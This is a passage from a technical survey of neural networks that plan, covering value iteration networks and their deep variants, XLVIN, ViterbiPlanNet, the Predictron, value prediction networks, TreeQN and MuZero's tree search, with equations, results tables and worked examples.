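| VIN | 150 | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |
| GPPN | 30 | 99.0% | 26.0% | 2.8% |
| GPPN | 300 | 95.4% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Highway VIN | 60 | 97.9% | 77.0% | 20.7% |
| Highway VIN | 300 | 98.7% | 92.3% | 90.1% |

The figures are percentages of mazes in which the agent reached the goal by any route within a step limit. The GPPN trained without trouble at every depth. At 60 layers it had the best score of all on short paths (99.1%) but solved almost none of the mazes with the longest paths. Wang and colleagues suggest that a network with less bias toward planning is better suited to learning patterns for short routes.

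Wang and colleagues also added ordinary shortcut connections to a VIN, without the random actions or the filter. That network did better than the plain VIN on the longest paths, but its best score was only 17.5%, so a deep network that trains well is not enough by itself.

### Five thousand layers

In *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), an overlapping team, returned to the idea behind Hyper-VIN and got it to work. Their Dynamic Transition VIN (DT-VIN) has the update

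$$V^{(n)}_{i,j}=\max_a\sum_{i',j'}T_{i,j,a,i',j'}\left(R_{i-i',j-j'}+V^{(n-1)}_{i-i',j-j'}\right)$$

The transition weights $T$ now have the cell's position $(i,j)$ as an index. One convolutional layer produces them by mapping the 3×3 patch of maze around each cell to that cell's weights for four actions. This takes 324 parameters, compared with 36 for a shared kernel of the same size. A small local network is enough because whether a move succeeds depends only on nearby walls.

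A softmax then turns the entries of $T$ into positive weights that sum to one, so they behave like probabilities, unlike those in a VIN. Without the softmax, a 600-layer DT-VIN failed on every task because its gradients grew until the parameters overflowed. The softmax may help explain the difference from Hyper-VIN, whose published update puts no such limit on its weights.

DT-VIN also changes the training signal. A VIN normally learns only from the error after its last layer, while DT-VIN's "adaptive highway loss" measures errors at intermediate layers as well:

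$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{(x,y,l)}\ \sum_{\substack{l\le n\le N\\ n\ \text{divisible by}\ 10}}\ell\left(f^{\pi}\left(V^{(n)}(x)\right),\,y\right)$$

Here $x$ is the map, $y$ the expert's move, $l$ the length of the shortest path, $f^{\pi}$ the part that turns values into a move, $\ell$ the error in that move, $N$ the number of layers and $M$ the number of terms in the sum. In a 600-layer network, a starting point 23 steps from the goal adds an error term at layers 30, 40, 50 and so on up to 600, 58 in all. A starting point 550 steps away adds only six. The sum leaves out layers too shallow for the goal to have influenced the values at the starting point, because a move chosen there would be a guess.

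This is extra supervision, because the network learns from both the correct move and the number of iterations the problem should need. In imitation learning the expert's path provides $l$, but a reinforcement learner would have to estimate it, which Wang and colleagues list as a limitation. Applying an error at every layer, regardless of path length, worked worse than using no intermediate errors.

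They tested the networks on mazes with four possible moves. Each figure below is the best result over the depths they tried.

| Maze and path length | VIN | GPPN | Highway VIN | DT-VIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35×35, 1–100 steps | 68.4% | 95.7% | 90.7% | 100.0% |
| 35×35, 100–200 steps | 0% | 0.4% | 65.5% | 99.99% |
| 35×35, 200–300 steps | 0% | 0% | 54.4% | 99.8% |
| 100×100, 1–600 steps | 45.1% | 75.7% | 69.1% | 99.98% |
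| 100×100, 600–1,200 steps | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99.6% |
| 100×100, 1,200–1,800 steps | 0% | 0% | 0% | 88.7% |

On the largest mazes, DT-VIN did best with 5,000 layers, while VIN and Highway VIN, with the same depths available, did best with 600. Memory limits held the GPPN to 600 layers. Even on the 35×35 mazes, a GPPN of that depth took 182 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 53 for DT-VIN. The GPPN's scores of zero on 100×100 mazes with paths over 600 steps are therefore weak evidence about its design.

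At 35×35, the GPPN failed on practically every path longer than 100 steps, even though it had up to 600 layers and no path was longer than 300 steps.

Two things complicate the comparison. The training mazes contained many more short paths than long ones, which may hurt a flexible network more than one that applies the same rule at any distance. The GPPN was also trained without the adaptive loss on intermediate layers that helped DT-VIN. When Wang and colleagues replaced DT-VIN's cell-dependent kernel with a shared one but kept this loss, performance fell sharply. This shows that the loss alone is not enough for a VIN, but not whether it would be enough for a GPPN.

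### Planning without a grid

All these networks need a map whose cells are the states. For a video game screen, or a robot arm described by its angles and speeds, the designer does not know which states lie next to each other. ATreeC, a relative of TreeQN, instead learns a model that predicts the next state for each action, uses it to build a small tree of possible futures, predicts a reward or value for each node, and runs a value-iteration-style update on the tree.

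Deac, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoners are Implicit Planners*, identify a weakness in this approach that they call the algorithmic bottleneck. If a network has too little data to predict the rewards well, its errors carry over into the plan, and reducing each state to a single number discards information that might have corrected them.

Their network, the eXecuted Latent Value Iteration Network (XLVIN), keeps a whole vector for each state. A graph neural network, in which each node updates its vector using those of its neighbours, does the planning. Its training begins away from the task:

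1. Deac and colleagues generate random artificial decision problems and run ordinary value iteration on them, recording the values after every sweep.
2. They train the graph network to predict each sweep's values from those of the previous one.
3. They discard the parts that read and write single numbers, keep the middle part, and freeze its weights.

The rest of XLVIN then learns by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a model-free method, with a small additional loss for predicting the next state's vector. To choose an action, XLVIN expands every possible action a few steps ahead and runs the frozen part over the resulting tree. The number of branches grows exponentially with depth, but Deac and colleagues saw no further gain beyond four steps.

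XLVIN did better than the alternatives when trained on little experience. On CartPole, a pole-balancing task, it averaged 199.2 points after training on ten recorded episodes, compared with 104.6 for a plain PPO agent and 117.1 for ATreeC. On Acrobot, where the agent must swing up a two-jointed arm, XLVIN reached −353 after 100 episodes, though its scores varied widely between runs, while the alternatives stayed at the lowest possible score of −500. On LunarLander, a spaceship-landing task, XLVIN scored modestly higher, with 99 against 91 for PPO and 84 for ATreeC. ATreeC is the fairer comparison because its settings matched XLVIN's except for the planning step.

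Neither baseline contains a graph network that skipped the pretraining on value iteration, so we can't tell from these scores how much of the benefit comes from the algorithm and how much from the graph network itself. A test on 8×8 mazes gives more direct evidence that XLVIN uses the algorithm. A linear formula could predict the true optimal values from a state's vector, explaining about 85% of their variation before the frozen part ran and nearly all of it afterwards.

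Deac and colleagues also added random noise to the planner's inputs. Ordinary value iteration chose better actions than the frozen network when the inputs were exact, but the network soon did better as the noise increased. XLVIN therefore has a looser representation than a VIN. Deac and colleagues trained its repeated step to imitate value iteration sweep by sweep, using the algorithm's intermediate results, instead of writing the step into the layer as in a VIN.

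### A planner in training and at use

Seminara, Moltisanti and Furnari (2026), in *ViterbiPlanNet*, tested whether a planning algorithm has to be present while the network learns. Their task is to watch two short clips, one from the start and one from the end of a procedure such as making a sandwich, and name the steps in between. They first count how often each action follows another in the training videos and store the frequencies in a fixed graph. The Viterbi algorithm, a classical method for finding the most probable sequence of hidden states, then finds the best path through the graph:

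$$\delta_t(j)=b_t(j)\,\max_i\left[\delta_{t-1}(i)\,\omega(i,j)\right]$$

The frequency $\omega(i,j)$ measures how likely action $j$ is after action $i$, and the network's output $b_t(j)$ scores how well action $j$ fits the clips as step $t$. The value $\delta_t(j)$ is the score of the best sequence ending in action $j$ at step $t$. Like value iteration, the algorithm repeatedly takes a maximum over neighbours. Seminara and colleagues replace the maximum with a smooth approximation so that gradients can pass through the algorithm to the network. The layer has no trainable weights.

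They then switched the algorithm on and off separately in training and at inference, when the trained network produces a plan. The table gives the share of three-step plans that were entirely correct on CrossTask, a set of 2,750 instructional videos. The ranges cover different ways of applying the algorithm at inference.

| Algorithm in training | Algorithm at inference | Correct plans |
|---|---|---|
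| No | No | 32.5% |
| No | Yes | 30.8–33.0% |
| Yes | Yes | 37.7–38.5% |
| Yes | No | 20.1% |

Adding the algorithm to an already trained network gained almost nothing. Training the network through the algorithm gained about six points, but only if the algorithm remained in place afterward. At least here, this training did not teach the network to plan without the algorithm. A network trained with it and then run without it did far worse than one that never had it, because the network had learned to score how well each action fits the clips but relied on the graph to order the actions.

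Seminara and colleagues also compared ViterbiPlanNet with SCHEMA, a transformer-based model of similar size that applies the Viterbi algorithm only to its finished predictions. ViterbiPlanNet's lead narrowed as the training data grew, to 38.5% against 37.2% on the full set. The lead was wider, at 27.8% against 16.1%, when the networks trained on six-step plans and then had to produce three-step ones.

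### When structure pays

The results on dataset size conflict with those of Lee and colleagues, whose looser network had its largest advantage when data was scarce. The most likely reason is that the planners differed in how much they had to learn. A VIN must learn its rewards and transitions by backpropagating errors through 20 or more iterations, and on small datasets that difficulty may outweigh the benefit of the structure. The Viterbi layer starts with its transitions already counted and runs for only a few steps. XLVIN's planning step was also in place and frozen before training on the scarce data.

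Path length explains much of the other conflict. On mazes of moderate size, where most starting points are near the goal, replacing the maximum with an LSTM made the network more accurate and usually steadier. On paths of more than about 100 steps, the networks that stayed closer to value iteration did much better. They also needed other changes, since the plain VIN has a stronger planning bias than the GPPN and still failed on those paths. In DT-VIN, these changes included cell-dependent transitions, constrained weights and a training signal matched to path length.

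The successful designs all made the planner easier to train, and some also made it more faithful to value iteration. The GPPN's good average results show that gradient descent can train a repeated layer to plan accurately over short distances, even if the layer has no maximum operation and no dedicated place to store values. Its accuracy collapses on long paths, which suggests that the rule it learned stops working when repeated more times. However, nobody in these experiments trained it mainly on long paths or with DT-VIN's intermediate losses.

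## Rollouts and trees inside the network: the Predictron, value prediction networks and TreeQN

In some problems, such as Sokoban or a video game seen only through its screen, the states don't correspond to cells on a map. For these, several teams built planners that work forward from the current situation, as tree search does. An encoder turns the observation into a block of numbers called the abstract state. A learned model repeatedly predicts the next abstract state from the current one, and small additional networks predict a reward and a value at each step.

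The abstract state need not resemble the environment. Silver, van Hasselt and colleagues (2017) argue in *The Predictron* that planning well in a game requires predicting the score. A model that gets the scores right can ignore the enemies' shapes and colours, and one of its steps can jump to the end of a corridor. Later researchers named this requirement value equivalence. Oh, Singh and Lee (2017) add in *Value Prediction Network* that images often contain things with no bearing on reward, such as a moving background, and that a model that predicts whole images has to predict these too. The drawback of an abstract state is that nobody can tell by looking at it whether the model's third step represents the situation three moves ahead.

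### The Predictron

The Predictron predicts the total discounted reward in an environment that runs on its own or under a fixed policy. It does only the evaluation part of planning, because it has no alternative actions to choose between.

The encoder produces an abstract state $\mathbf{s}^0$. The model then maps each state $\mathbf{s}^k$ to a next state $\mathbf{s}^{k+1}$, a reward $r^{k+1}$ and a discount $\gamma^{k+1}$, and a value network gives an estimate $v^k$ of everything still to come. The superscripts count internal steps, which need not match time steps in the environment. Stopping after $k$ steps gives one estimate of the total, the $k$-step "preturn":

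$$g^k=r^1+\gamma^1\left(r^2+\gamma^2\left(\dots+\gamma^{k-1}\left(r^k+\gamma^k v^k\right)\dots\right)\right)$$

The Predictron combines the preturns for all depths from 0 to $K$. At each step the network also outputs a number $\lambda^k$ between 0 and 1, which controls how much of the answer comes from deeper steps:

$$g^{\lambda}=\sum_{k=0}^{K}w^k g^k,\qquad w^k=(1-\lambda^k)\prod_{j<k}\lambda^j\ \text{ for } k<K,\qquad w^K=\prod_{j<K}\lambda^j$$

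Suppose a Predictron takes two model steps and produces the numbers below.

| Step $k$ | Reward $r^k$ | Discount $\gamma^k$ | Value $v^k$ | Preturn $g^k$ | $\lambda^k$ | Weight $w^k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.5 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 × (1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 1.062 | none | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 |

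The final estimate is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.72 + 0.4 × 1.062, or about 0.81. Without lookahead it would be 0.5, which undervalues the reward of 1 predicted at the second step. If $\lambda^0$ were 0, neither model step would affect the estimate, so the network can use a different depth for each input.

Training moves every preturn toward the observed return, and separately adjusts the $\lambda$ values so that the mixture matches it too. The error does not measure whether $\mathbf{s}^2$ resembles the encoding of a real later state. Silver and colleagues also tried an update that moves each preturn toward the mixture, and so needs no observed return. On maze predictions, the network needed fewer labelled examples when they added one such update per ordinary update, and fewer still when they added nine.

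### A path built up in order

To see what the internal steps compute, Silver and colleagues generated 13×13 mazes in which about 15% of the cells were walls. A fixed policy, which chose each move based on which of the four adjacent cells were walls, walked 60 steps from a random start. The network received the maze and the starting position and had to mark every cell the walk had visited. The correct answers showed only the finished path, not the order of the steps.

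A Predictron with six model steps made almost perfect predictions. Silver and colleagues plotted each preturn multiplied by its weight to show what each depth contributed. In their six examples, the path grew outward from the start, often by several cells per model step, and the network completed an easy path in two steps. They conclude that "sequential plans emerged spontaneously".

The design probably encouraged this order. Each model step passes the state through three 3×3 convolutions, so information can travel at most three cells per step, and the policy's next move depends only on nearby walls. This makes following the walk from its start the natural solution. Because the policy was fixed, the network had learned to simulate a walk and never had to choose between routes.

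### Which parts of the Predictron helped

Silver and colleagues used two harder tasks to test which parts of the design mattered. In 20×20 mazes, the network had to predict, for each of the 20 cells on the diagonal, whether an open route connected it to the bottom-right corner. In a simulated game of pool, it received five video frames and predicted 280 quantities, such as how soon and how often each ball would hit another or enter a pocket. They trained networks with all eight combinations of three design features and compared their prediction errors.

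| Feature | What happens without it | Effect of including it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and discounts | All rewards are 0 and all discounts 1, so the model only passes a state along | Large improvement on both tasks |
| $\lambda$ mixture | Only the deepest preturn counts | Further improvement, especially on pool |
| Usage weighting | Training counts all preturns equally, instead of by their weight in the mixture | Further improvement |

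Without rewards or the mixture, the Predictron becomes an ordinary deep network that makes one prediction from its last layer. Silver and colleagues compared the full version with such networks, using tied or separate weights and including or omitting shortcut connections between steps. The Predictron had lower errors in every pairing, at every depth from 2 to 16 model steps. Its additional output layers give it more parameters than a plain network of the same depth, but this did not explain the result, because a Predictron with 1.3 million parameters still did better than plain networks with 4.9 million.

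The variant with the mixture but no rewards could also draw an answer from every depth, but it did worse than the full design, so part of the benefit seems to come from adding up rewards along the way. Each step can add the part of the answer it has just computed, and later states don't have to carry it forward. This would help even if the numbers in the reward slot did not predict any real reward.

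The better predictions also led to better decisions. Silver and colleagues ran 256 possible pool shots, at 128 angles and two speeds, through the network and played the one with the highest predicted chance of pocketing balls. Over 50 attempts, the Predictron's choices pocketed 27 balls, compared with 10 for an equally deep convolutional network. The researchers compared the shots in a loop they wrote outside the network.

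### Value prediction networks

The value prediction network (VPN) of Oh and colleagues adds actions to the model. Given an abstract state and an action, it predicts the reward, the discount and the next abstract state, and it can therefore build a tree. An action here may last several time steps, such as moving along a corridor to the next junction. For a planning depth $d$, the network computes

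$$Q^d(s,a)=r+\gamma V^d(s'),\qquad V^d(s)=\tfrac{1}{d}V(s)+\tfrac{d-1}{d}\max_{a}Q^{d-1}(s,a)$$

where $V^1(s)$ is just the value network's estimate $V(s)$. The fractions give equal weight to the estimates from every depth along the best branch. To limit the cost, the search follows the four most promising actions at each node down to depth three, and only the best one after that.

Training uses this tree only to choose the agent's actions and to help set the targets. The model produces the estimates that gradient descent adjusts by running forward again, without branching, along the actions the agent took. The error compares the predicted values and rewards along this path with targets made from the real rewards and, at the end of the recorded stretch, a value that an older copy of the network computes by tree search. No gradient passes through that search.

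Oh and colleagues tested the VPN on Collect, a small maze in which the agent has 20 steps to pick up as many goals as possible. Collecting the nearest goal first works fairly well, but finding the best route requires comparing many orders. The table gives average rewards on mazes of the type used in training, on mazes with fewer goals or more walls, and on a version in which goals move at random and actions sometimes repeat. DQN, the deep Q-network, is a model-free network that directly outputs a value for each action.

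| Method | Original | Fewer goals | More walls | Random version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest goal first | 8.61 | 5.13 | 7.79 | 7.58 |
| Exhaustive search, assuming no randomness | 9.71 | 5.82 | 8.98 | 7.64 |
| DQN | 8.66 | 4.57 | 7.08 | 7.85 |
| VPN, depth 1 | 8.94 | 4.92 | 7.64 | 7.84 |
| Planner that predicts the map, depth 5 | 9.30 | 5.45 | 8.36 | 7.55 |
| VPN, depth 5 | 9.29 | 5.43 | 8.31 | 8.11 |

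On the unfamiliar mazes, DQN did worse than the nearest-goal rule, while the five-step VPN still did better than the rule. Predicting the whole map worked as well as predicting values when the environment was deterministic, but worse when it was random. In the random environment, the map-predicting network output a blurred average of the possible maps, whose value differs from the average value of those maps. This is good evidence for letting the abstract state differ from the observation.

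Oh and colleagues found that VPNs trained with more than two steps of lookahead scored higher when they searched deeper than in training. The more lookahead a VPN had in training, the worse it did when its search was cut to a single step. VPNs rely on their search, much as the network trained through the Viterbi algorithm relied on its planner.

On Atari video games, the VPN looked only three steps ahead, about half a second of play, and outscored DQN on seven of nine games. Oh and colleagues suggest three possible explanations, which the Atari scores can't distinguish: the lookahead itself may have helped, predicting several steps of rewards may have taught the network better features, or searching may have produced more accurate training targets.

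### TreeQN and ATreeC

TreeQN puts the whole tree inside the network that training adjusts. It can replace the value network in any deep reinforcement learning method with discrete actions. The encoder produces an abstract state $z$, this time a plain vector with no map-like layout. The transition function has two stages:

$$z^{\text{env}}=z+\tanh\left(W^{\text{env}}z\right),\qquad z^{a}=z^{\text{env}}+\tanh\left(W^{a}z^{\text{env}}\right)$$

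The matrix $W^{\text{env}}$ covers changes that happen whatever the agent does, and each action has its own matrix $W^a$ for its effects. A small two-layer network predicts a reward for every action, and a single linear layer gives the value of a state. Every node in the tree uses the same functions. TreeQN applies every action to every state down to a fixed depth, then works back toward the root:

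$$Q(z,a)=r(z,a)+\gamma\,\bar V(z^a),\qquad \bar V(z)=(1-\lambda)V(z)+\lambda\,b\big(Q(z,\cdot)\big)$$

At the leaves, $\bar V$ is just $V$. The weight $\lambda$ mixes a node's own value with the result from below it. In place of a maximum, the function $b$ takes a weighted average that favours high values:

$$b(x)=\sum_i p_i x_i,\qquad p_i=\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

Consider a tree of depth two with actions A and B, a discount of 0.9 and $\lambda=1$. At the root, A gives a reward of 0 and B gives a reward of 1. After A, taking A again gives a reward of 2 and taking B gives 0, and both leaves have value 0. After B, both actions give a reward of 0, but A leads to a leaf with value 0.5 and B leads to a leaf with value 0.

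1. The four estimates at the lower level are 2 and 0 after A, and 0.45 and 0 after B.
2. After A, the weights $p$ are 0.88 and 0.12, so $b$ is 1.76. After B they are 0.61 and 0.39, so $b$ is 0.27.
3. At the root, A is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1.76, or about 1.59, and B is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.27, or about 1.25.

The tree gives A the higher value, although B has the larger immediate reward. An ordinary maximum would also have selected A, with values of 1.8 for A and 1.405 for B.

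During training, a maximum passes gradient only to the branch with the highest estimate, which was one likely cause of trouble in very deep VINs. The average $b$ passes gradient to both branches. Its derivative with respect to $x_i$ is $p_i(1+x_i-b)$, which after action A is 1.09 for the stronger branch and −0.09 for the weaker one. The second value is negative because a slight increase in the weaker estimate shifts weight toward the poorer option, which lowers the average. After action B, where the estimates are closer, the derivatives are 0.72 and 0.28.

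In Q-learning, the error applies only to the value of the action the agent took. If the agent took A, the gradient reaches both branches below A but neither branch below B. B's transition matrix still receives a gradient because it also appears under A. ATreeC turns the root values into action probabilities with another softmax and learns them with an actor-critic method, which trains a policy alongside a separate value estimate. Changing one action's probability changes the others, so ATreeC's gradient reaches all four leaves at every update.

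### Results by tree depth

TreeQN was first tested on a box-pushing game with 12 boxes, five goals and six obstacles on an 8×8 grid. Obstacles reduce the agent's reward but don't block its movement, so it gets stuck less often than in Sokoban. TreeQN learned faster than DQN and reached better policies at every tree depth, and trees of depth two and three did better than a tree of depth one. ATreeC scored higher than TreeQN and well above a plain actor-critic agent (A2C), but tree depth made no clear difference to its scores, partly because they were already close to the maximum. On Sokoban, ATreeC solved 57% of levels after a billion steps, compared with 99% for the generic recurrent network of Guez and colleagues.

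The Atari results cover nine games. Each score below is the average of five training runs, and the number after a network's name is its tree depth. "Deep DQN" is DQN with two extra layers that have tied weights and shortcut connections, which makes it roughly a TreeQN without branches or reward predictions.

| Game | DQN | Deep DQN | TreeQN-1 | TreeQN-2 | A2C | ATreeC-1 | ATreeC-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
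| Alien | 1,969 | 1,906 | 2,321 | 2,497 | 2,673 | 3,448 | 2,813 |
| Amidar | 1,033 | 825 | 1,030 | 1,170 | 1,525 | 1,578 | 1,566 |
| Crazy Climber | 71,623 | 53,101 | 107,983 | 104,932 | 102,776 | 102,546 | 110,712 |
| Enduro | 625 | 745 | 800 | 825 | 642 | 678 | 649 |
| Frostbite | 3,968 | 493 | 2,254 | 581 | 297 | 1,035 | 281 |
| Krull | 7,860 | 8,605 | 10,836 | 11,035 | 5,784 | 8,227 | 8,134 |
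| Ms. Pacman | 2,774 | 2,410 | 3,030 | 3,277 | 4,352 | 4,866 | 4,450 |
| Q*bert | 14,468 | 15,094 | 15,688 | 15,970 | 24,451 | 25,159 | 25,459 |
| Seaquest | 3,465 | 3,575 | 9,302 | 8,241 | 1,734 | 1,734 | 2,176 |

TreeQN did better than plain DQN on every game except Frostbite, and its depth-two version outscored the deep DQN on all nine, so extra layers alone don't explain the benefit. Most of the benefit was already there at depth one, where the tree predicts a reward and a next-state value for each action and stops. Adding a second level raised TreeQN's score in six games, mostly by a little, and raised ATreeC's in only three. With five runs per score and large differences between runs, these results are weak evidence that looking further ahead helps in Atari.

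TreeQN-2 also beat the VPN's published scores in seven games. But the plain DQN trained for the TreeQN paper beat those scores in six, so part of TreeQN-2's lead probably comes from a better training setup.

### Why the trees stay shallow

Mittal and Lee (2024), in *Differentiable Tree Search Network*, measured the time and memory a full tree needs on Procgen, a set of 16 games that generate new levels as an agent plays. With 15 actions, a tree of depth two has 225 leaves and a tree of depth three has 3,375. A training step took 43 milliseconds for a plain Q-network and 357 for TreeQN at depth two. At depth three, TreeQN ran out of memory on a graphics card with about 11 gigabytes.

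MCTS handles this problem by exploring only the promising branches, but this makes a network harder to train by gradient descent. Mittal and Lee prove that the output of a full tree changes continuously with the weights. If the weights also decide which nodes to expand, a tiny change in them can produce a different tree and make the error jump. Their network, D-TSN, avoids this by picking each node to expand at random, with higher probabilities for more promising nodes. Training then reduces the expected error over all the trees that might result, which does change continuously with the weights.

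Mittal, Kang and Lee (2025) compared the two designs in *Learning to Search from Demonstration Sequences*, using a 20×20 grid in which a robot must leave a central hall to reach a goal outside. They trained all the networks on 1,000 recorded routes from halls with two exits. The test also included halls with one exit, where the way out is often longer.

| Network | Success, two exits | Success, one exit |
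|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-network | 94.5% | 47.1% |
| TreeQN, depth 2 | 95.4% | 51.8% |
| Separately trained model with best-first search | 93.2% | 86.9% |
| D-TSN | 99.0% | 99.3% |

When the longer route appeared, TreeQN's score fell almost as far as that of a network with no tree, which suggests that two levels of lookahead didn't teach it a general way of finding routes. The two search-based methods expanded ten nodes for each decision, choosing them as they went.

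Training the model through the search also made it more reliable. When Mittal and colleagues raised the number of expansions from 10 to 50 at test time, the separately trained model dropped from 86.9% to 80.4% on one-exit halls, because longer searches accumulate more of the model's errors, while D-TSN stayed above 99%. D-TSN's advantage over TreeQN was much smaller on Procgen, where the recorded play was far from optimal.

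### Tying the model to the environment

Training through the tree only requires the root values to be right. TreeQN was also tested with two additional loss terms, called grounding, meant to make the parts inside the tree match the environment. Reward grounding compares the predicted rewards along the actions the agent took with the rewards it received. State grounding compares each predicted abstract state with the encoding of the observation that followed.

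They varied the strength of reward grounding and state grounding on one game, Seaquest. Moderate reward grounding improved the score, but state grounding didn't help at any strength, so they used only reward grounding in later experiments. They argue that real rewards already form part of the target for the root value, so learning to predict them serves the main goal directly, whereas matching abstract states teaches the network nothing that appears in that target and may compete with it.

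Later evidence is mixed. D-TSN used both kinds of grounding, and removing them together lowered its one-exit score from 99.3% to 91.1%, still far above TreeQN's. Two experiments with MuZero, which also plans over abstract states, point in different directions:

- In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), researchers found that a loss much like state grounding was the most valuable of their additions when data were scarce. They also trained a decoder to turn abstract states back into images. It could largely reconstruct the predicted states of a model trained with the loss, but not those of a model trained without it.
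- In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), researchers made MuZero predict future observations in five environments, including Sokoban. The model became more accurate, but the agent's performance barely changed.

The amount of data may explain much of the disagreement. When experience is limited, comparing predicted states with real ones gives the model many more corrections than rewards alone. A model trained on plenty of experience can become good enough for its purpose without matching real states. TreeQN's result also comes from one game and one form of the loss, so it is weak evidence against state grounding in general.

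### What the nodes stand for

Without grounding, the predicted states can drift far from the encoded ones. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) plots two paths through the space of abstract states, one made by encoding each real observation and the other by encoding only the first and running the model forward. The two paths occupied completely different regions. Such a model may still predict values well, because its value network can learn to predict them from states in both regions.

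The TreeQN paper acknowledges that, without the extra losses, the network can be seen as model-free, with a layout borrowed from tree search that gives it a useful inductive bias. On this reading, it is an ordinary value network that reuses its weights in a tree pattern. In trained trees, the values sometimes matched sensible reasoning, with good action sequences scoring above poor ones, but the agent often didn't follow the highest-scoring branch.

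The tree may still be a plan despite such a mismatch, because an agent that searches again after every move can change its plan for good reasons. Oh and colleagues saw VPNs depart from their first plans because they replanned at each step. But frequent mismatches make it harder to read a branch as a forecast of what the agent will do. TreeQN's designers found no effective way to tie the model's parts strongly to the environment without losing performance, and they left interpretable plans to future work. The design fixes how the nodes combine, but training can store in them anything that makes the root value accurate, even if it doesn't describe a future state.

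## MuZero: tree search over a learned model

Unlike TreeQN, MuZero doesn't backpropagate through its search, so it can train without holding a whole tree in memory and can run hundreds of simulations per move. MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019), builds on AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero's search used the real rules of the game to work out each position. MuZero runs nearly the same search but replaces the rules with a learned model.

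### Three functions and a search

The learned part of MuZero consists of three functions.

| Function | Formula | What it computes |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | $s^0=h(o_1,\dots,o_t)$ | An abstract state from the observations so far |
| Dynamics | $r^k,s^k=g(s^{k-1},a^k)$ | The reward and next abstract state after an action |
| Prediction | $\mathbf{p}^k,v^k=f(s^k)$ | A policy and a value for an abstract state |

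In Go, $h$ receives the last eight board positions; in Atari, the last 32 frames and the actions that led to them. The abstract state is a stack of 256 grids, 19×19 in Go and 6×6 in Atari, so it keeps a spatial layout, unlike TreeQN's vector. The dynamics function is deterministic, so it makes one prediction for each action even where the game involves chance.

The search is a version of MCTS. Every action $a$ at every node $s$ has a visit count $N(s,a)$, an average result $Q(s,a)$ and a prior $P(s,a)$, which is the probability that the prediction function assigns to it. Each simulation starts at the root and repeatedly takes the action with the highest score:

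$$a=\arg\max_{a}\left[Q(s,a)+P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}\left(c_1+\ln\frac{\sum_b N(s,b)+c_2+1}{c_2}\right)\right]$$

With $c_1=1.25$ and $c_2=19{,}652$, the last bracket is 1.25 at the start and only 1.29 after 800 visits, so its growth hardly matters. An action's bonus is proportional to its prior, grows as the search visits other actions, and shrinks as the search visits the action itself. The basic MCTS formula gives untried actions an unlimited bonus, so the search tries each of them early. With MuZero's formula, the search may take a long time to try an action with a small prior.

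The walk ends when it reaches an action that the search has not tried from the current node. The dynamics function computes the reward and the new abstract state, the prediction function computes a policy and a value for that state, and the program adds the state to the tree. Each simulation calls each of these functions at most once.

The program then passes the result back to the root. If the new node is at depth $l$, its predicted value is the starting result, $G^l=v^l$. Working upward, the action taken at depth $k$ receives its own reward plus the discounted result from the level below,

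$$G^k=r^{k+1}+\gamma\,G^{k+1}$$

and its average $Q$ moves accordingly. Suppose a simulation takes two steps with predicted rewards of 0 and 1 and ends in a state with value 0.5, with a discount of 0.9. The second action receives 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45, and the first receives 0 + 0.9 × 1.45 = 1.305. Atari scores can run into the thousands and would swamp the bonus, so the program rescales every $Q$ to lie between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest averages found in the tree so far.

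When the simulations run out, the program turns the visit counts at the root into a policy and samples its move from it:

$$\pi(a)=\frac{N(a)^{1/T}}{\sum_b N(b)^{1/T}}$$

In Atari, Schrittwieser and colleagues lowered the temperature $T$ from 1 to 0.25 during training, which gives the most-visited action a larger share.

The designers fixed this procedure, including the selection rule, the one new node per simulation, the averaging and the number of simulations. The network learns the abstract states, transitions, rewards, priors and values that the procedure uses. AlphaZero also used the rules of the game at every node to determine the legal moves and whether the game had ended. MuZero checks legality only at the root, where it can query the environment. Deeper in the tree, it relies on the network learning to give almost no probability to moves that never occur, and the search can continue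 past the end of the game.

### A search of eight simulations

In this example, a puzzle has two actions at the root, A with a prior of 0.7 and B with a prior of 0.3. Values lie between 0 and 1, there is no discount, and no reward comes before the end, so the values need no rescaling. An untried action has $Q=0$. Before the first simulation, all visit counts are zero, so both scores are zero, and we assume the program breaks the tie in favour of the higher prior. The "result" column gives an invented value that each simulation sends back to the root, and the formula determines the rest.

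| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Action taken | Result | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A | 0.4 | 0.4 | none |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.38 | A | 0.2 | 0.3 | none |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.53 | A | 0 | 0.2 | none |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.65 | B | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 1.08 | B | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 1.08 | B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 1.03 | B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
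| 8 | 0.78 | 1.00 | B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The first simulation follows A and returns the prediction function's value for the resulting state. The next two go further along that branch and get worse results, so A's average falls until B's bonus exceeds A's score. The search ends with three visits to A and five to B. With $T=1$, the search policy is 0.375 for A and 0.625 for B, and the search's estimate of the root value is (3 × 0.2 + 5 × 0.8) / 8, or 0.575. With $T=0.25$, the program would choose B about 89% of the time.

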